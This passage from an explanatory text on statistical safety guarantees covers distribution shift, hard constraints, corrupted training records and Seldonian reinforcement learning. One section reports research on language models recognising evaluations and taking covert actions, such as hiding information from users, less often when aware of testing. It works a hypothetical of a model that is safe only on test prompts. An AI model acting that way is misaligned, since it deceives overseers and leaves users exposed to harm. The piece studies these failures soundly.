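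In distributionally robust methods, the user specifies how far the new distribution may be from the old one, rather than a ratio between them, and the guarantee covers every distribution within that distance. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance that allows every case to change slightly and a small share of cases to change completely. Suppose each prediction error can grow by at most r, except in a share p of cases, where it can take any value. To cover a share 1 − α of new cases, the user takes the 1 − α + p quantile of the old errors and adds r. Even if all the cases that change completely had errors below that quantile, a share 1 − α would remain, and their errors would grow by at most r.

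For the employer's line with slope 0.95, a band of 1.87 points either side covers 95% of the original applicants. Allowing for r = 0.2 and p = 2% widens the band to 2.27 points, before any margin for sampling error. The method can't handle a change as large as the hospital's, where the violation rate rose by eight points. Even with r = 0, p would have to be at least 8%, so for α = 5% the hospital would need the 103% quantile, which doesn't exist. Shifty can handle such a large change because it assumes much more about what stays the same.

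*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and derives versions of both that control α and δ under a shift. Both versions need a known bound on the distance between the calibration and test distributions, which data from before the shift can't provide. The 2017 objection to chance constraints, that users seldom know the distribution of their data, applies here in a milder form to every method, including Shifty. For example, the employer has to predict how many applicants will pay for help with their résumés.

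### Constraints built into the model

Clipping and projection layers with an exact formula enforce their constraints on every input, so their guarantee still holds when the distribution of inputs changes. This is the clearest advantage of hard constraints over statistical tests.

The guarantee depends on the description of the safe set, which was wrong for the cart on the sloping floor. The employer has a similar problem with the slope of 0.984, because paid résumés make group A's scores too high on average. When 20% of group A pay, the line with this slope has a d of about 0.165 and breaks the limit, even though the slope is still inside the range the employer declared safe.

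Layers that move a prediction towards a curved permitted set in steps are more likely to fail when the data change, because the network's raw predictions on unfamiliar inputs may start too far from the set for the steps to reach it.

### Corrupted records

The data can also be wrong before deployment. In the employer's Hoeffding test, the difference between two applicants' errors lies between −12 and 12. One corrupted pair out of 3,000 can therefore shift the sample value of d by up to 24/3000 = 0.008, and ten can shift it by up to 0.08, most of the permitted 0.1. An employer who knows that at most ten pairs are corrupt can add 0.08 to the margin, but the proof does not apply if the employer wrongly assumes that none are.

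Reinforcement learning can be far more sensitive. Its safety test often uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, and gives more weight to records that the new policy would have made more likely, so a few records can dominate the estimate. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how much the worst possible corruption could change the result. In a simple grid world and a diabetes simulation, they added corrupted records to data sets of 1,500. For one standard estimator, a single record was enough to make the test accept a policy worse than the old one. For another, it took 49 records, about 3% of the data.

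Their analysis assumes an attacker, but they point out that ordinary faults, such as badly written medical notes, an insulin pump with the wrong settings, or sensors that fail in severe weather, can also corrupt data. A method that withstands the worst corruption of a given size also withstands accidental corruption of that size.

Ozisik and Thomas propose Panacea, an algorithm that caps the weight of any one record. The user states the largest number of records that could be corrupt and how much they may inflate the estimate, and Panacea calculates the cap from these. In the diabetes simulation, the estimator that had failed after one corrupted record withstood 64 with a strict setting, but still failed after one with a loose setting.

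A low cap also reduces the weight of genuine records, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. The protection holds only if the number of corrupt records does not exceed the user's bound. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing that bound on known error rates in data processing, which would help with accidents more than with deliberate tampering.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently if a prompt shows signs of coming from a test. The held-out prompts in HC-RLHF are new to the model, but they may not look like prompts from real users.

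Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. This shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

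In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But they also found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested and more when they were not, so they could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

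The assumption that fails is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the deployment cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful responses to 5% of users' prompts but to only 0.1% of prompts that it takes for a test, and that it recognises 90% of test prompts. Its rate of harm on the test is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

A developer wants to certify that a model's harmful response rate is at most 1%, with δ = 0.05. The model's rate on the test distribution is 0.59%. With 299 prompts and no harmful responses allowed, the model passes 17% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the test can allow 83 harmful responses, and the model passes more than 99% of the time. The larger test is worse for users because it more accurately measures the rate on the test distribution, which is not the rate they face in deployment.

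Weighting could in principle correct this. A developer who knew which test prompts the model had taken for real ones could count only those, and would measure the 5% harm rate that users experience. But the developer can't observe this directly, and the model's written reasoning may not mention it. If the model recognised every test prompt, weighting couldn't help, because the test would include no cases where the model believed the prompt was real.

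A more reliable remedy is to draw the test cases from real use. During a limited release, people can judge a random sample of the model's responses to users. The sample sizes calculated earlier then apply again, as long as the users and their prompts stay similar. But this exposes some users to the model before the test is complete.

### Behaviour that nobody constrained

All these remedies assume that someone has defined the harm. Thomas and colleagues limit their claim to users who know what they want to prevent but have had no effective way to specify it. They exclude behaviour "that the user never considered".

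Adding constraints helps only up to a point, partly because each one gives a model another way to fail the test. Giguere and colleagues also note that some definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied at the same time, and they advise practitioners to choose definitions with experts in the field and the people affected.

When someone discovers a new kind of harm, the developer can often test for it without retraining. Suppose a recruiter notices that the employer's line seems to underrate people who have changed careers. The employer can write a new g for this harm and evaluate the existing line on the old held-out applicants. The test is valid if neither the line nor the new g was chosen using those applicants, and if they still resemble current applicants. The employer also needs to know which of the old applicants had changed careers, and may not have recorded this if it had never considered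 the question.
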